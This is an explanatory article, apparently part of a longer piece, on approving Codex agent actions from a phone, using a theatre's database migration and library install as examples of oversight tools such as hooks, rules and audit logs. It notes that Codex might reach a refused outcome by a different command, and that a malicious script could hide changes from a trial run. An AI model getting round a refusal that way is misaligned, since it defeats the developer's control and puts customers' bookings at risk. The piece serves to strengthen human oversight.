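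Standing rules are the decisions least suited to a phone, because Codex may suggest one while asking about a single command. The developer on the bus who meant to decide on one command can end up deciding on hundreds. The rule can usually wait, since approving the command once keeps the task moving. In the evening, the developer can write the rule at the computer and use `codex execpolicy check`, described in OpenAI's documentation, to see how it would treat a particular command.

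Opinions differ about whether to approve diffs from a phone. At launch, Axios pictured a user in a coffee shop approving "the final output over your matcha". Verdent, a company that sells AI coding tools, advises users to wait until they are at a desk to review the final diff, merge the change (add it to the project's main version) or release it to the live site. Verdent has a product to promote and gives no data, but it is right to treat the release differently from the earlier steps. By default, Codex has already edited the project when the developer reads the diff, so accepting a small change from the bus only leaves it there and doesn't affect customers until somebody publishes it.

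How much the developer can undo also depends on how often they commit, which means saving the project's current state to its Git history. OpenAI advises users to commit often so that they can go back in small steps. Codex has to ask before each commit, and approving one is among the more useful things to do from a phone, since it makes later mistakes easier to undo.

### Installing a library in a disposable environment

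Suppose Codex is working in a container that holds a copy of the theatre's code but no customer records and no passwords for the live site. It asks to install a newer version of the date library the site already uses.

The developer has to check that the library's name is spelled correctly, the version is the expected one, and the request comes from the container. The last check is easy to miss because the ChatGPT app lets users switch between hosts. On the Mac, the same command would run outside the sandbox and could access the family photos.

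If the library is malicious, it could copy the theatre's code and steal the Codex login stored in the container. The developer would have to cancel that login, delete the container and start again from the last commit. This might take an afternoon, but the bookings would be safe.

The greater danger comes later, if the library ends up in the version of the site that customers use. Deleting the container won't help then. The developer can reasonably approve this one installation from the bus, without creating a standing rule, as long as they treat publishing the result as a separate decision.

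### Changing the live database

A migration is a script that changes a database's structure or converts its data. Suppose the theatre's database stores refund deadlines in local time, and Codex has written a migration to convert them to a single standard time. The script adds a column for the new deadlines, fills it in for every booking and deletes the old column. Codex asks to run `npm run migrate`.

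On the screen, this request is about as short as the one for the library, but the developer needs to know much more:

- which database the command will change, which often depends on a setting stored elsewhere;
- whether the conversion is right for performances close to a clock change;
- whether customers can still book while the migration runs;
- whether a recent backup exists, and whether anyone has ever tried to restore one.

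Even a good backup would not make the migration fully reversible. If the theatre made its last backup at 3 a.m. and the developer notices the mistake at 4 p.m., restoring the backup loses 13 hours of bookings and refunds. Customers have already paid for some of those bookings. The developer could try to correct the deadlines instead, but the script has deleted the original values.

From the bus, the best reply is probably to refuse and tell Codex to keep the old column and test the migration on a copy of the database filled with invented bookings, since real ones would put customers' details on another computer. Keeping the old column makes a wrong conversion much easier to repair. The developer can run the revised migration from a desk and delete the old column some weeks later, once it's clear that the refunds are correct.

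Waiting can also do damage. If a faulty release stops all bookings on the morning Christmas tickets go on sale, it may be better for a developer on the bus to approve a return to the previous version than to wait until the afternoon. Approving it is much safer if the developer has practised the same command.

### When only the hard requests are left

Auto-review removes most of the easy requests. The three requests that still reached a person in OpenAI's snapshot were probably not routine downloads, because Codex had found no safer way to continue.

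Few requests are easier to handle on a phone, because a developer who gets only three has time to read them and hasn't learned from a long run of harmless ones to expect another. But the remaining requests are harder to judge from a phone. They are more likely to resemble the migration, and they reach a developer who may not have looked at the task for hours. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same problem. Seeing fewer harmless requests may not make the developer more alert, since people in Yan's experiment did no better with fewer of them.

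But fewer requests are also easier to put off, since three can often wait until the evening. The phone is then most useful for alerting the developer, who can answer easy requests on it and find a computer for hard ones.

The automatic reviewer can also help with the hard requests. According to OpenAI, its reviews in the Codex app can include a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. Overruling a refusal is more awkward, because the only method OpenAI described in May was in Codex's terminal interface.

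### Better requests, and what Codex offers

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to improve approval requests. With Codex, some of these depend on hooks, which are scripts that a user or company writes and that Codex runs automatically at set points in its work. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, one kind runs when Codex is about to ask for approval. It receives the command, the folder and any reason Codex has given. The script can allow the command, refuse it or leave the decision to the user. If several scripts disagree and one refuses, the command is refused. Another kind runs before a command starts and can block or rewrite it. OpenAI lets companies install hooks that employees cannot turn off.

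OpenAI documented most of the features below in May and June, and its release notes up to 18 November add a few more.

| Remedy | Reason for it | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| State the effect beside the exact command | The command's text may not show what it changes | Partly: Codex may give a reason |
| Show a trial run | The developer can look at a result instead of predicting one | Not built in, but a hook can add one for some commands |
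| Limit a permission in time | A standing rule outlasts the task that prompted it | Session approvals end at a restart; standing rules have no expiry date |
| Hold irreversible actions until the user is at a computer | The developer can investigate more easily there | No such setting |
| Require a second check | Another person or program may notice what the first missed | Hooks can check as well; a second person cannot |
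| Log who approved what, and on which device | A company can find out whether phone approvals are worse | Optional log of decisions, with no device listed |

**OpenAI already shows users the effect of their approval when an agent makes a purchase.** OpenAI's *Notes de version* (2026) announced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID. The effect of a migration is much harder to state than a price.

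A person can write part of the explanation in advance by adding a justification to a command rule, and Codex may show it in the approval prompt. The theatre's developer could make Codex ask before every `npm run migrate` and add the justification "this changes the live bookings". A hook can also add a warning. According to Releasebot, OpenAI's latest improvements were to the terminal interface, where since November users can expand the details of a file change while the prompt is open, and approval notifications show more of the command. Mitchell and colleagues caution that explanations can be wrong and can make people too trusting, which is a good reason to keep the exact command on the screen as well.

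A trial run avoids some of this guesswork. Many migration tools can print the changes they would make without making them, and a hook could rewrite the command to use that option. The developer would then read the output on the phone. This works for honest mistakes, but a malicious script could leave harmful changes out of the trial output and still make them in the real run.

OpenClaw, a separate product that can run Codex, already puts time limits on approvals. When a user chooses "allow-always", the approval lasts only for a limited session window and covers only the exact same command in the same folder. A company could write a Codex hook that allows a command until Friday. The hook would have to replace the standing rule, because Codex doesn't run approval hooks for commands that need no approval.

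A developer can easily hold an action until they are back at their desk by leaving the approval request unanswered. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* explains that a request pauses the agent's turn until an answer arrives, so the command and the rest of that turn will wait. Automating this is harder, because neither the command rules nor the information that hooks receive shows which device the user will answer on. A hook could perhaps check whether anyone has used the Mac's keyboard in the past few minutes and refuse the migration if not. That would be a homemade workaround, and after a refusal Codex might try to do the same thing another way.

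Some second checks only confirm who is holding the phone. Orbiter's marketing page *One app for agent approvals* advertises Face ID for "production deploys, deletes, and risky package" operations. Like number matching, Face ID cannot show that the person understood the command. Codex's release notes for 18 November mention reporting the "biometric type in user verification responses", but not what the user would be verifying.

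Mitchell and colleagues suggest having an additional person review consequential actions, but OpenAI's documentation describes no way to require two people's approval. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Remote Control and Mobile Pairing* (2026) presents remote control as a way for colleagues to watch or step in. However, OpenAI requires the phone and the host to use the same ChatGPT account, so a colleague would need the developer's login. Auto-review doesn't add a check because it replaces the user as reviewer. A hook can add one by refusing any command that names the live database and leaving the developer to decide on the others.

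Codex can also send a record of approvals to a server that the company chooses, although this is off by default. According to OpenAI, the record includes whether an action was approved and whether the decision came from a user or a setting. It does not include the device, so a company could not use it to compare refusals on phones with refusals at desks. The *Codex Manual* also mentions audit logs that large customers can get through a separate service, but it does not list their contents.

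A log of the developer's answers would still not show how good those answers were. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long it takes and how well they recover from mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. For Codex on a phone, that could mean recording whether the developer opened the diff before approving.

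### More rules to click through?

This sorting could make the problem worse. A developer who no longer reads one kind of prompt may not read six kinds, and a "high risk" label is easier to ignore if it appears on every third request. People may also put commands in whichever category causes the fewest interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They want better tools but don't think any interface can fully eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

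Sorting requests before they reach the developer should reduce their number. Software can allow harmless actions that are easy to undo and block actions that nobody should approve in a hurry, so the developer answers only the rest. Codex already supports some of this with an approval policy that keeps certain kinds of prompt and automatically rejects others. It also shows no prompt for forbidden commands, so the developer can't approve them.

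Somebody still has to sort the commands correctly, and Codex may get the same result with a different command. A rule against `npm run migrate` does not cover a command that runs the migration script directly. For the same reason, OpenAI describes hooks that run before a command as a guardrail rather than a complete boundary. The theatre's developer can protect the live database more reliably by keeping its password off the computer where Codex runs. A hasty approval on the bus could then still damage the project, but it would not give Codex the password it needs to change the bookings.
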